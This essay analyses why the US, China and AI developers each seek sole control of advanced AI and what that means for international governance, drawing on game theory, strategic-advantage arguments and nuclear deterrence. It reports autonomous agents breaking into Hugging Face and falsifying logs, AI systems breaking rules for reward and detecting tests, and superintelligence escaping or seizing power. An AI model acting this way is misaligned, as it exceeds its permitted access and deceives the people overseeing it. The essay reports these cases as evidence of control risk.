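# Why governments and companies want to control advanced AI themselves, and what that means for international governance

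## The argument and its terms

International governance of advanced AI would consist of treaties, shared institutions and informal understandings through which countries jointly limit or direct the most capable current AI systems and the systems that developers expect to surpass them. Very little of it exists. One explanation is that the governments and companies able to build such systems would each rather control them alone, so any international institution has to work against that preference. This explanation depends on several premises, some about what these governments and companies want and others about what they wrongly believe, and it can fail if any premise is false.

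Events in late September 2026 illustrate this inclination. On 25 September, at the end of Chinese President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the White House announced that the two countries would open a channel for communicating about AI incidents and hold further talks by November. China's State Council confirmed this the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) prints the two statements side by side, and their wording is nearly the same. Also on 26 September, President Donald Trump told reporters that he would "rather not integrate" AI work with China. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, as Reuters reported in *Trump says he does not want to 'integrate' with China on AI* (2026). Three days later he argued that a joint venture would mean "giving away secrets", according to MyJoyOnline's *Trump rules out joint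 US-China venture to develop AI*.

A government can agree to a warning channel and still refuse to share, because promising to report accidents gives up a little secrecy but leaves it every decision about its own AI. The same is true of the agreement that followed in Shenzhen in November. According to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the two presidents agreed there that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

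Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do essentially all the economically useful work people do. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. Since September 2026, the US government has also used "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in the White House text and the "AI Dialogue" in the Chinese text are the same thing.

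### Weights, compute and who has them

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical structure whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers called weights. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), a long essay against building AGI, describes training, in which developers repeatedly score the network's performance on a task and adjust the weights to improve the score. Nobody can tell from the finished weights how the model will behave, but they are easy to copy, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model.

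"Enough computers" is the hardest requirement to meet. Compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres needed to train and run AI, costs the leading companies many billions of dollars. It is also harder to steal than a model's weights, which a thief could carry off on a few disks. Aguirre points out that only a handful of companies make the specialised hardware. Nvidia, an American company, designs the most widely used AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML in the Netherlands. Places like Taiwan and the Netherlands are among the middle powers, which do not lead in AI but have some leverage over those that do.

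The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. DeepSeek is the best known of several Chinese developers. Aguirre notes that the founders of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepMind (now Google's AI laboratory) set out specifically to develop AGI. In Trump's view, "there is nobody in third place" behind the United States and China. The size of the gap between those two is less clear. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, said at a panel that the United States keeps an advantage but that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reported.

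### What control consists of

At the September summit Xi called for AI to remain "under human control", a remark that The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* set against Trump's resistance to restrictions. Xi was talking about people keeping command of machines. Trump's worry was which people, and the argument is about that. Control in this sense has four parts:

- deciding what to build, including how capable a system to train and with what safeguards;
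- deciding who gets access, either to the running model or to the weights themselves;
- deciding what those people may use it for;
- being able to stop it.

An actor has own control if it has the last word on all four parts. If it decides jointly with others, they have shared control, and if a competitor decides, that is rival control. The fourth part, the ability to stop a system, also depends on the system itself. VOA reports that during a safety exercise in July 2026, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done. During such an incident, perhaps nobody has the ability to stop the system.

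Three cases are hard to classify under this definition. One is a company whose government can take it over. Normally the company makes all four kinds of decision, and in September 2026 the US government seemed content with that. After a White House lunch with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and others, Trump described a shared belief in "tremendous self-regulation", MyJoyOnline reported. But a government can use export-control law, and in a crisis it can write new law. It helps to ask whose decision would stand if the two disagreed. A determined government could almost certainly stop a model. It could also decide who can use the model, and how, by seizing the weights. It would have more trouble deciding what to build next, because that depends on engineers who may not want to work for it.

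A government can also overrule a company only on matters it knows about. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, told VOA that Washington and Beijing would each need domestic rules requiring the big AI companies to report serious incidents before either could pass on a warning. So the company has working control, and the government has a reserve power to overrule it. The strength of that power depends on what the government knows and how far it is willing to go.

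A country that hosts data centres for a foreign company is in a weaker position than it may seem. It controls the land, the electricity supply and the police, so it can switch off the machines on its soil. But it can't stop copies of the model running elsewhere, and it has no say in what the company trains. Even the supply of machines may depend on a third party. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need licences, with an exemption for companies headquartered in the United States, according to *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, on the news aggregator Head Topics. The aim was to stop Chinese companies from using data centres abroad to access chips that American rules bar them from buying. An American company building in Malaysia can therefore import chips more freely than a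 Malaysian one can. The host has some bargaining power, but the US government makes much of the decision about access.

Some developers publish their models' weights, and Aguirre wrote in 2025 that Meta planned to do this even with AGI. A developer that does this decides what to build but permanently gives up the other three parts of control, since anyone can download the weights, alter the model, remove its safeguards and run it, and no one can recall the copies. Control over that model then lapses. No rival gains it, and it isn't shared, because nobody makes decisions jointly. This is a limited problem for the definition, partly because very large models are of little use to people without a data centre, so compute still restricts access. The developer also keeps control over its next model, which matters more because the argument concerns whichever systems are the most advanced.

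### The argument in steps

1. Whoever controls the most advanced AI gains a large advantage over everyone else.
2. Each actor ranks own control above shared control, and shared control above rival control.
3. Nobody can rely on a promise from the eventual winner to share later.
4. Each actor overrates its own fitness to hold control.
5. So each actor, left alone, seeks own control.
6. So an international body works only if its members do better by joining than by keeping control, or if nobody can keep control unseen.

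The first four steps are premises and the last two are conclusions. At the extreme, the advantage in step 1 would be a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all others. Aguirre thinks fear of a rival gaining such a lead drives an arms race, but he also thinks the expected advantage is illusory. He defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence at or above the best human level, and he argues that such a system would take power rather than give it to its owner. If he is right, step 1 is false for AGI. The conclusion that everyone seeks to control advanced AI themselves could still be true, though, because governments and companies act on what they believe they would gain.

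There is a gap between the ranking in step 2 and the behaviour in step 5. An actor that goes its own way only gets a chance at own control. Write *O*, *S* and *R* for what own, shared and rival control are worth to it, and *p* for its chance of coming out ahead. Suppose that the race ends with either it or its rival in control. Going alone is then worth *pO* + (1 − *p*)*R*, and joining is better whenever

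*p* < (*S* − *R*) / (*O* − *R*).

Suppose an actor values own control at 100, shared control at 60 and rival control at zero. It should then agree to share control whenever its chance of winning is below 60 per cent, even though it would prefer own control. A country that is "leading by a lot", in Trump's phrase, has less reason to share than one that is behind.

The actor has more reason to go alone if it doubts its partners' promises. If it gives them only an even chance of keeping their word, and expects a breach to leave the rival in charge, joining is worth 30 instead of 60, and it will go alone at any chance of success above 30 per cent. Overrating its own fitness to govern can have the same effect. If it trusts its partners completely but values its own control at 200 because it expects to govern so wisely, the threshold again falls to 30 per cent.

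Misjudged odds do similar harm. With the original numbers, two rivals who each put their own chance of winning at 70 per cent will both refuse to join. They cannot both be right, since the two chances can add up to no more than 100 per cent, and if the true odds are even, both would have done better to accept. (The sum leaves out the risk that the race itself ends in war or a catastrophic accident, which would make going alone less attractive for everybody.)

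By this argument, the designers of an international body can make shared control more valuable, make the promises behind it more credible, or make going alone less valuable. Visibility mostly does the last of these, because others who can see an actor trying to pull ahead can respond before it succeeds. An unstated assumption in step 6 is that they are able to respond. A body that could detect a secret project but not act against it would not change the calculation much. Aguirre argues that the concentrated chip supply chain makes both enforcement and verification (checking that another party is keeping an agreement) feasible.

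### Two senses of "bias"

The word "bias" in "bias towards own control" covers two different things. One is a conflict of interests, which is the part of the inclination that would remain if every actor's beliefs were accurate. Trump's refusal to work jointly with China is an example. If the United States does lead, a joint project would give Chinese developers knowledge that they lack, and a perfectly informed American president could still refuse for that reason.

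The other is an error in belief. Aguirre writes that each participant in the race, company or country, believes it will be the best steward of the power that AI brings. At most one can be the best, so if his description is accurate, the rest are mistaken. This is self-serving judgement, which means overrating one's own fitness to hold control or a rival's ill will.

Mistaken beliefs and conflicting interests need different remedies. Better information can correct a mistaken belief, at least in principle. A company might learn from outside evaluations that its safeguards are no better than a competitor's, and a government might learn from years of contact that its rival is less hostile than it assumed. Information can't remove a conflict of interests, and might even worsen it if a government discovers that its lead is larger than it thought. Easing that conflict means changing what each actor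 stands to gain or lose.

Real disputes tend to mix mistaken suspicion with conflicting interests, and the two can be hard to separate. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes a 2024 meeting in Switzerland between American and Chinese officials about AI risk. According to people who attended, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to US export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser and so a party to the dispute, told the newspaper that Chinese officials "naturally" see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap. Trump expressed a similar suspicion of China after the September summit, saying, "What they want to do is stop our progress". Each suspicion is mistaken only to the extent that the other side meant what it said about safety, and the export controls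 gave Chinese officials some grounds for suspicion. Evidence of sincere motives might have eased it, but the export controls would have remained.

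## Strategic advantage: what sole control would be worth

The first premise of the argument is that whoever controls the most advanced AI gains a large advantage over everyone else. The extreme case is a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2014 as technological and other superiority great enough for "complete world domination". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adopts his definition. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses one that also requires the advantage to last, under which the holder can get its way through every kind of power indefinitely.

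An ordinary military lead is weaker than this, shorter-lived, or both. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs between 1945 and 1949. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) notes that this monopoly brought great influence but was followed by an arms race. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has spoken of an "eternal 1991", in which the United States and its allies would permanently keep the position the country held after the Soviet collapse, though the actual lead in 1991 was an ordinary one. Commercial leads usually fade too, because competitors invest and imitate. RAND, an American research institute, leaves open whether an early lead in AGI would also fade or would let the leader shut rivals out permanently.

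The competition for advanced AI has a finishing line only if the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that there is no race for GDP. If advanced AI brings only ordinary leads, the runner-up loses money and standing but may catch up later, and the other countries together remain too strong for the winner to dominate. Much of the fear of rival control assumes that the winner's advantage would be decisive.

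### How a small lead could become decisive

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes a way for the first AGI project to end up as a de facto world government. It assumes that the builders can make the system do what they intend. They must then decide what to put in the document that sets its aims and rules, and the obvious choice is to give the project's governing board the last word. The board would control the AGI and whatever the AGI builds next. If the AGI can do AI research, it helps to make a better system, which does the research faster. Researchers call this feedback loop an intelligence explosion. If the explosion is large enough, the project soon has superintelligence while everyone else has roughly what the project had some months before.

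Such a project might automate more than 99 per cent of the economy, raise an army very quickly, or disarm other powers without bloodshed. It might also stop anyone else from building superintelligence, by sabotage, persuasion or force. The project could hand power back, for instance by publishing its models, but only if it chose to, so the outcome would depend on the kind of promise that, according to step 3, nobody can rely on. Forethought calls the list speculative and published the note as work in progress. How much of this would happen depends on how fast the explosion is, how long it lasts and how little the project needs from outsiders such as chip suppliers.

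A lead can grow in this way even if the follower never slows down. Two economies that both grow at 3 per cent a year, one of them a year behind, stay 3 per cent apart for ever. Suppose instead that growth speeds up, so that output at time *t* is proportional to 1/(*T* − *t*), where *T* is the date at which the formula reaches infinity. (Real growth would hit some limit first.) The ratio between the leader and a country one year behind is then 1 + 1/(*T* − *t*), with time in years. Ten years before *T* the leader's economy is 10 per cent larger, and one month before *T* it is thirteen times as large.

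Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* examines this acceleration as a route to a decisive advantage without aggression. Forethought concludes that the leading country could come to produce more than 99 per cent of world output, but only if it tried hard to. The analysis does not consider whether other countries would use force to prevent it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays on an AI race with China were reportedly read in Washington, had the same acceleration in mind when he wrote that a lead of "mere months could be decisive" (quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025).

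### Why a government is likelier than a company to get there

Forethought considers a private company the least likely builder to become a world government, because it already has a government above it. That government starts with far more soldiers and police, can watch what the company does, and can take it over once its power becomes obvious. A national project has no such authority above it, though other countries could still threaten war or withhold parts needed for chipmaking until the project gave them access to the weights. A consortium of governments would face even fewer outside checks, since it would have more military power and might include the whole chip supply chain. Forethought nevertheless prefers a consortium of democracies, because the other members could oppose any member that turned authoritarian.

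So a company that believes in an intelligence explosion should expect its government to intervene before it can gain the largest advantage. But a fast explosion would leave the government little time to find out what was happening. Forethought's reason for discounting companies is therefore weakest if the explosion is fast, which is also when the advantage would be greatest.

Foreign governments may not care whether a company or a state owns the leading AI laboratory, so an American company's lead can alarm Beijing even if the American government is not involved. According to research that Patell and Guest cite, Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that mastered the board game Go, as an extension of American state power.

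### Whether a lead would last

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in AI capability would let its owner dominate a rival one step behind. A country on step 30 might overwhelm one on step 15 but not one on step 29. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also argues that the size of the gap matters and that arriving a week earlier does not, but predicts that a wide gap would disempower China. Military power also takes time to build. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work on earlier general-purpose technologies which suggests that strength would depend on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, and progress in robotics has been comparatively slow.

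Followers have several ways to close the gap. They can copy the leader's model instead of paying the rising cost of discovering how to build the next one. One way is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a competitor's model, and another is stealing the weights. In mid-2025, observers generally put AI companies' security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five would keep out the best-resourced state attackers. A company could not reach level four or five within a few months. A thief would still need skill and computers to run and improve the stolen model. A government that saw itself losing might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres.

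The available evidence suggests that the leaders have not pulled far ahead of their followers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in July 2025 that many frontier models had openly available weights, so a follower could begin by downloading one. McGuire judged in 2026 that China still had reason to think it could catch up. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports, for example by letting Nvidia's H200 chips go to China under certain conditions. Looser controls ease the follower's most serious shortage, which is of chips.

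None of this rules out a decisive lead later. A six-month lag covers one or two steps of the staircase when progress is slow, but could cover fifteen during an intelligence explosion. Better algorithms might give the leader gains that don't run into diminishing returns, and the leader's own AI might make theft much harder. Still, the evidence is a good reason not to assume that the loser gets nothing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes that assumption, setting the second mover's payoff at about zero on the grounds that the first would have superintelligent capabilities in every field. This makes racing look much more compelling than it would in a model where the second mover can catch up.

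### Nuclear deterrence

Even a very wide lead in AI might not be enough to dominate a country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that deterrence is a key check on technologically powerful states. To remove that check, an attacker would have to destroy nearly all of the other side's weapons at once or intercept nearly all that survived. The political scientist James Fearon thinks AI will not make either possible. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he points out that nobody can test such an attack under real conditions and that the defender has cheap countermeasures, including decoys, random movement and computers with no outside connection.

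A first strike is so hard because it would have to destroy nearly every warhead. If it destroyed 95 per cent of an arsenal of 400, twenty warheads would remain, and few leaders would accept losing twenty cities to gain supremacy. Rodriguez, who interviewed Winter-Levy and his co-author Nikita Lalwani, draws the same conclusion in her summary of the interview.

The opposing case is also serious. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large AI lead could allow a disarming strike, which no nuclear power has been capable of for decades. MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), note that a country with truly effective missile defence could strike first without destroying every enemy weapon, since it could stop the rest. Defenders also replace their equipment slowly. Construction of the first Columbia-class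 submarine began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that nobody could stay ahead of much faster science on such a schedule. Fearon's argument seems the stronger of the two for AI that resembles today's, but it is harder to apply to a superintelligence, whose methods nobody can list in advance.

Deterrence also protects only some of what a country might lose. Nuclear weapons can keep out an invader but can't preserve a country's share of world trade. A state that produced 1 per cent of world output could keep its borders and have very little influence over anything else, so another state could still achieve supremacy by economic means.

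Governments will act on what they believe, whether or not it is right. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stresses that fear of a disarming strike could provoke a preventive attack even if no such strike were possible. Belief in a decisive advantage therefore makes control of advanced AI look more valuable to governments and makes pursuing it more dangerous.

### What racing would cost

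*Against racing to AGI* mainly argues that racing serves no country's interest, not even the likely winner's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as letting speed govern a country's decisions about AI. They initially accept that AGI is near and would be decisive, then add up the downsides of racing.

They call an event catastrophic if it kills at least 100 million people or is comparably bad, and they describe five ways in which AI might lead to one. AI systems with goals of their own might seize power. A small group might use an obedient AGI to rule the world. A country that expected AGI to be decisive might start a war to stop its rival from getting it. A series of rapid shocks might break down the systems that hold societies together. Or competitive pressure might lead people to hand over decisions to AI bit by bit, until they no longer governed themselves. Research that makes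 AI obedient solves only the first. The others need laws, treaties and changes of habit, which take years in a democracy.

Advocates of racing reply that safety researchers learn most from the newest systems, so slowing development would also slow their research. This is partly right, but if racing doubles the pace of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Many of their tests are also of little use unless someone can halt development when a test goes badly, and a country in a race will be very reluctant to do that.

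Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum summarize the dispute as a set of payoffs to one of two competing countries. They intend only the ranking of the payoffs to matter.

| Outcome for one country | Advocates' view | After adding the risks | After doubting the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

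In the advocates' version, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In the last column, racing alone no longer beats mutual restraint, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. That is true only of strict dominance. Racing still does as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and better, by 1 to 0, if the rival races, so a country that took its rival's choice as fixed would lose nothing by racing.

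Their case therefore depends on how much one country's restraint influences its rival. Let *a* be the chance that the rival holds back if this country does, and *b* the chance that it holds back if this country races. Taken literally, the numbers make restraint worth 3*a* and racing worth 1 + 2*b*. If *b* is 20 per cent, restraint is better only if *a* is above 47 per cent. If restraint doesn't change the rival's behaviour, so that *a* equals *b*, it is never the better choice. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum believe the influence is substantial because they saw no real race under way in 2025, with governments investing little in frontier systems and researchers still moving between rival laboratories and countries. Rendall and colleagues still held in October 2026 that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* takes no position on how to respond to a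 rival that is certain to race, but it notes that human extinction might be much worse than the rival's victory. In that case, the 1 in the third row should be below zero, and restraint could be better even against such a rival.

### A winner without control

A developer that wins the race to superintelligence still loses most of its control over the technology if the system ignores its instructions. Rendall and colleagues explain this in terms of international relations. States live in anarchy, with no authority above them, and a state with a decisive advantage could put itself at the top of a hierarchy. But a superintelligence that escaped its makers "might itself become the hierarch".

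This objection is a problem for anyone who expects a great deal from winning. AI Frontiers argues that the more powerful a system would have to be to overcome a nuclear-armed rival, the worse it would be to lose control of it. An intelligence explosion would be the quickest way to a decisive lead, but it would also leave the least time for testing. Forethought's mechanism avoids this risk only because it assumes that the builders have solved the problem of control.

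How likely they are to fail is in dispute. Rendall and colleagues cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, and they note that frontier systems can often tell when someone is testing them. These systems are far short of superintelligence, so their failures are better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it will become. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports that in a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome.

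Aschenbrenner accepts the danger but draws the opposite lesson. He argues that a country well ahead of its rival can use part of its lead to work on safety during the critical months, while a country in a close race cannot risk the delay. Rendall and colleagues reply that this would work only if the United States reached superintelligence without provoking a Chinese attack and its government then wanted to use the lead for safety. In their judgement, the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be under control.

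### How the two beliefs combine

How much an actor wants sole control thus depends on how large it thinks the advantage is and how likely it thinks a loss of control over AI would be. The earlier sum comparing going alone with sharing left out catastrophe. Suppose now that an actor has an 80 per cent chance of winning, values shared control at 60 and values a loss of control over AI, whoever causes it, at −100. Suppose also that sharing carries no such risk, an assumption that favours sharing. If the advantage is decisive, winning is worth 100 and losing is worth zero. If it is only an ordinary lead, winning is worth, say, 65 and losing 50. The table shows how much better or worse going alone is than sharing.

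| | Loss of control unlikely (1%) | Loss of control likely (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive advantage | +18 | −16 |
| Ordinary lead | about 0 | −30 |

The inclination to build alone is strongest in the top left. Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" belongs there, at least if he gives little thought to losing control. With an ordinary lead and little danger, an actor is nearly indifferent between building alone and joining an international body, so a modest benefit from joining, such as access to a larger market, could decide the matter. With an ordinary lead and high danger, building alone is a bad bet even for a likely winner. Aguirre's view comes close to this, since he expects AGI to take power from its owner.

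The top right is the unstable case. Sharing is clearly better there if it is available. If the rival is certain to race and everyone faces the same 20 per cent risk, standing aside is worth −20 and racing is worth 44. An actor with these beliefs would share with a rival it trusted and race against one it didn't, which is why AI Frontiers calls the situation a trust dilemma.

Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a catastrophe must be for a country to pause rather than race. In their model of two countries, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe for both and pausing carries none. If the countries are evenly matched, are fairly sure what superintelligence requires, and expect the winner to take everything, the model's formulas imply that pausing is worthwhile when the rival also pauses if catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If the rival races, pausing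 is worthwhile only above about 8.9 times. If the winner takes only 70 per cent of the prize, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

A clear lead changes the result. If one country has an 88 per cent chance of winning when both pause, and catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good, the leader prefers to pause even if its rival races, much as Aschenbrenner hoped. But the country behind prefers to race, because it has only a 12 per cent chance of winning if both pause, and the leader's caution gives it a chance to get ahead.

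## Relative gains and commitment problems: why rivals decline to share

A country that is behind has a reason to reject a pause, since a pause locks in its disadvantage. But rivals also turn down deals that would leave both better off, and political scientists have three explanations. Each side may be unsure of the other's intentions, which leads to the security dilemma. Each may object to the other's gains even when it gains too (relative gains). Or each may know that the other will later have reason to break the agreement and that nobody could stop it (a commitment problem).

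These explanations support different steps of the argument. Relative gains are a reason to believe step 2, that actors prefer controlling advanced AI themselves to sharing control. The commitment problem is step 3. The security dilemma can start a race even if step 2 is false.

### A game of Share or Keep

Suppose two states each choose whether to share control of advanced AI or keep it to themselves. If both share, each gets a payoff of 6. If only one shares, it gets 0, and the other builds alone and gets 10 unless a catastrophe, which has probability *q*, leaves both with nothing. The state that builds alone therefore expects 10(1 − *q*). If both keep control, they race. Each has an even chance of getting the 10, but the race has its own probability of catastrophe, *p*, so each expects 5(1 − *p*).

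| Payoff to one state | The other shares | The other keeps |
|---|---|---|
| It shares | 6 | 0 |
| It keeps | 10(1 − *q*) | 5(1 − *p*) |

When *q* = 0.3, keeping is worth 7 against a partner that shares, while sharing is worth 6. Against a partner that keeps, racing is worth something and sharing is worth nothing. Each state therefore keeps, whatever it expects the other to do, and if *p* is 0.6 they get 2 each when they could have had 6 each. This is again a prisoner's dilemma, so trusting the partner doesn't help.

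If *q* rises to 0.5 and *p* stays at 0.6, keeping control while the other state shares is worth only 5, compared with 6 if both share. A state that is sure its partner will share will therefore share too. But a state that expects its partner to keep control should do the same, since that is worth 2 and sharing alone is worth 0. This is a trust dilemma. If *s* is the chance that the partner shares, sharing is worth 6*s* and keeping control is worth 5*s* + 2(1 − *s*), so sharing is better only if *s* is above two-thirds. Two states that are each 60 per cent confident that the other will share will both keep control, although each would prefer that they both share.

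One dilemma changes into the other at *q* = 0.4. Above that level of risk, step 2 is false as written, because each state values shared control more than sole control. The states may still race, but only out of fear of each other. Whether rivals face a prisoner's dilemma therefore depends largely on how dangerous it is to build alone, and a government that underestimates the danger may think it faces one when it doesn't. The online essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* has sliders that let readers enter their own estimates of the chance of catastrophe.

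### The security dilemma

The trust dilemma was earlier called the stag hunt, after a story by Rousseau. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, used it to explain why states that want the same thing can fail to get it. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers stag, so he leaves his post only if he doubts the others. He may suspect that one of them hasn't understood the plan or can't resist a rabbit. Voicing this doubt makes things worse, because the others then begin to doubt him.

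Many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less safe. Jervis calls this the security dilemma. Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid other countries' coasts and cut them off from their colonies. When Germany built a large fleet before the First World War, British ministers saw it as a weapon aimed at them and often overlooked how exposed German trade already was to the Royal Navy. AI creates the same problem, because a system that helps a government find and repair flaws in its own networks can also find flaws in other countries' networks.

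Jervis reproduces a 1903 British army memorandum about a railway towards Seistan, on the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum compared three outcomes: only Britain builds, only Russia builds, or both do. It favoured building because Britain would be much worse off if only Russia built. It did not mention the outcome in which neither builds, which is the top-left cell of the table above. People who discuss AI only in terms of who wins the race leave out the same cell.

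In Jervis's view, the security dilemma depends most on how much a state loses if it is exploited, meaning that it cooperates while the other side does not. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. When American officials debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would be catastrophic. In the game, the exploited state gets 0. If it got 1 instead, say because it was sure to keep access to the winner's models, the trust needed for sharing would fall from two-thirds to one-half. Belief in a decisive strategic advantage raises the trust needed, because it makes being exploited look fatal.

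### Relative gains

So far we have assumed that each state cares only about its own payoff. Joseph Grieco's 1988 article *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* accused liberal theorists of misunderstanding how the lack of a world government discourages cooperation. They had concentrated on cheating, but Grieco argued that a state may also refuse a deal it expects its partner to honour, if the partner would gain more and could later use that advantage against it.

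To add this to the game, subtract *k* times the rival's gain from each state's payoff. A state with *k* = 0 doesn't care how its rival does, and a state with *k* = 1 minds its rival's gain as much as it values its own. With *q* = 0.5, sharing with a partner that is certain to share is now worth 6 − 6*k*. Keeping is still worth 5, because the rival gets nothing. Once *k* is above one-sixth, keeping is better, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. That isn't an extreme attitude. It describes a state that would give up slightly more than one unit of its own to deny its rival six. (If the state minds the gap between the two payoffs, and not the rival's total, the threshold is one-fifth.)

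Even a small *k* makes agreement harder. At *k* = 0.1, the two states still face a trust dilemma, but each must now be 85 per cent sure that the other will share before it does so itself, up from 67 per cent. At *k* = 1, sharing and racing are both worth nothing to either state, so no agreement could improve on the race.

So a state can prefer controlling AI itself to sharing control, even if it thinks building alone has an even chance of ending in disaster. Trump raised this kind of objection when he said a joint venture with China would give away secrets.

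Two other political scientists disputed how much relative gains matter. One of them, Duncan Snidal, argued that they matter less as the number of states grows, because a state that refuses a deal to hold back one rival falls behind all the others that keep making deals. With only two states, there are no others to fall behind, so a state loses much less by refusing. If nobody is in third place in AI, as Trump says, the United States and China are close to the two-state case, where Grieco's argument is strongest. The argument is much weaker for the middle powers, which have many potential partners and would mostly hurt themselves by refusing them all.

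Robert Powell argued that a state can care about relative gains without wanting to be ahead for its own sake. It worries about a rival's gains if the rival could use them to fight without unacceptable losses, and has little reason to worry otherwise. On this account *k*, a state's sensitivity to relative gains, depends on what the technology can do and isn't a fixed trait of the government. It should be low for a system that reads medical scans and high for one that could locate every missile submarine. If nuclear deterrence will survive advanced AI, as James Fearon expects, nuclear powers have less reason to fear one another's gains from it.

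### The commitment problem

Even if the two states understand each other's motives perfectly and care only about their own payoffs, they may still be unable to agree. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, began with the fact that war is costly, so there should nearly always be some settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. One reason they may not reach it is a commitment problem, in which at least one side would have an incentive to break the settlement later and no authority exists to enforce it.

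Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers living in peace to a gunfight. Both would gain from promising to leave each other alone, but without a sheriff to enforce the promises, neither has good reason to believe the other. When people expect to meet again, the threat of retaliation often makes them keep such promises, but it can't do so here because the victim would be dead.

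The Share or Keep game can produce the same problem. With *q* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.6, a race is worth 2 to each state. Suppose they instead agree that state A will build alone and give state B half of its gains. A succeeds half the time and then hands over 5 of its 10, so each state expects 2.5, and both prefer this to the race. But if success gives A a decisive advantage, B cannot make it share. B can see this in advance, so it values the promise at 0 and chooses the race, which is worth 2.

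A may have been sincere when it made the promise, but A or its next government will be free to change its mind. This is the reasoning behind step 3, and it depends on step 1. If A's lead were less decisive, or if A still needed B's chipmaking machines, B could punish A for breaking the promise, which would make the promise more credible.

Fearon finds commitment problems in three settings. In pre-emptive attacks, striking first brings a large advantage. In preventive wars, a declining state fights now because a rising one can't commit to restraint later. In disputes over strategic territory, a concession also makes the other side stronger. Powell (2006) argues that all three share the same basic mechanism. Advanced AI could trigger it if it shifted power quickly enough. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to the period before one state reaches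 superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war. Refusing to share might therefore lead to war, not only to a race.

Fearon also describes how secrets alone can prevent agreement. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a fifty-fifty chance if it attacked at once. The two estimates added up to more than 100 percent, like those of the two rivals in the first section who each expected to win the AI race. Japan's government knew better than Russia's how strong its army was, and it would have accepted a compromise. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it simply said its army was strong, and explaining how it planned to win would have made it less likely to win. A laboratory with a secret breakthrough faces much the same problem, because the most convincing proof of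 its lead would also help a rival copy it.

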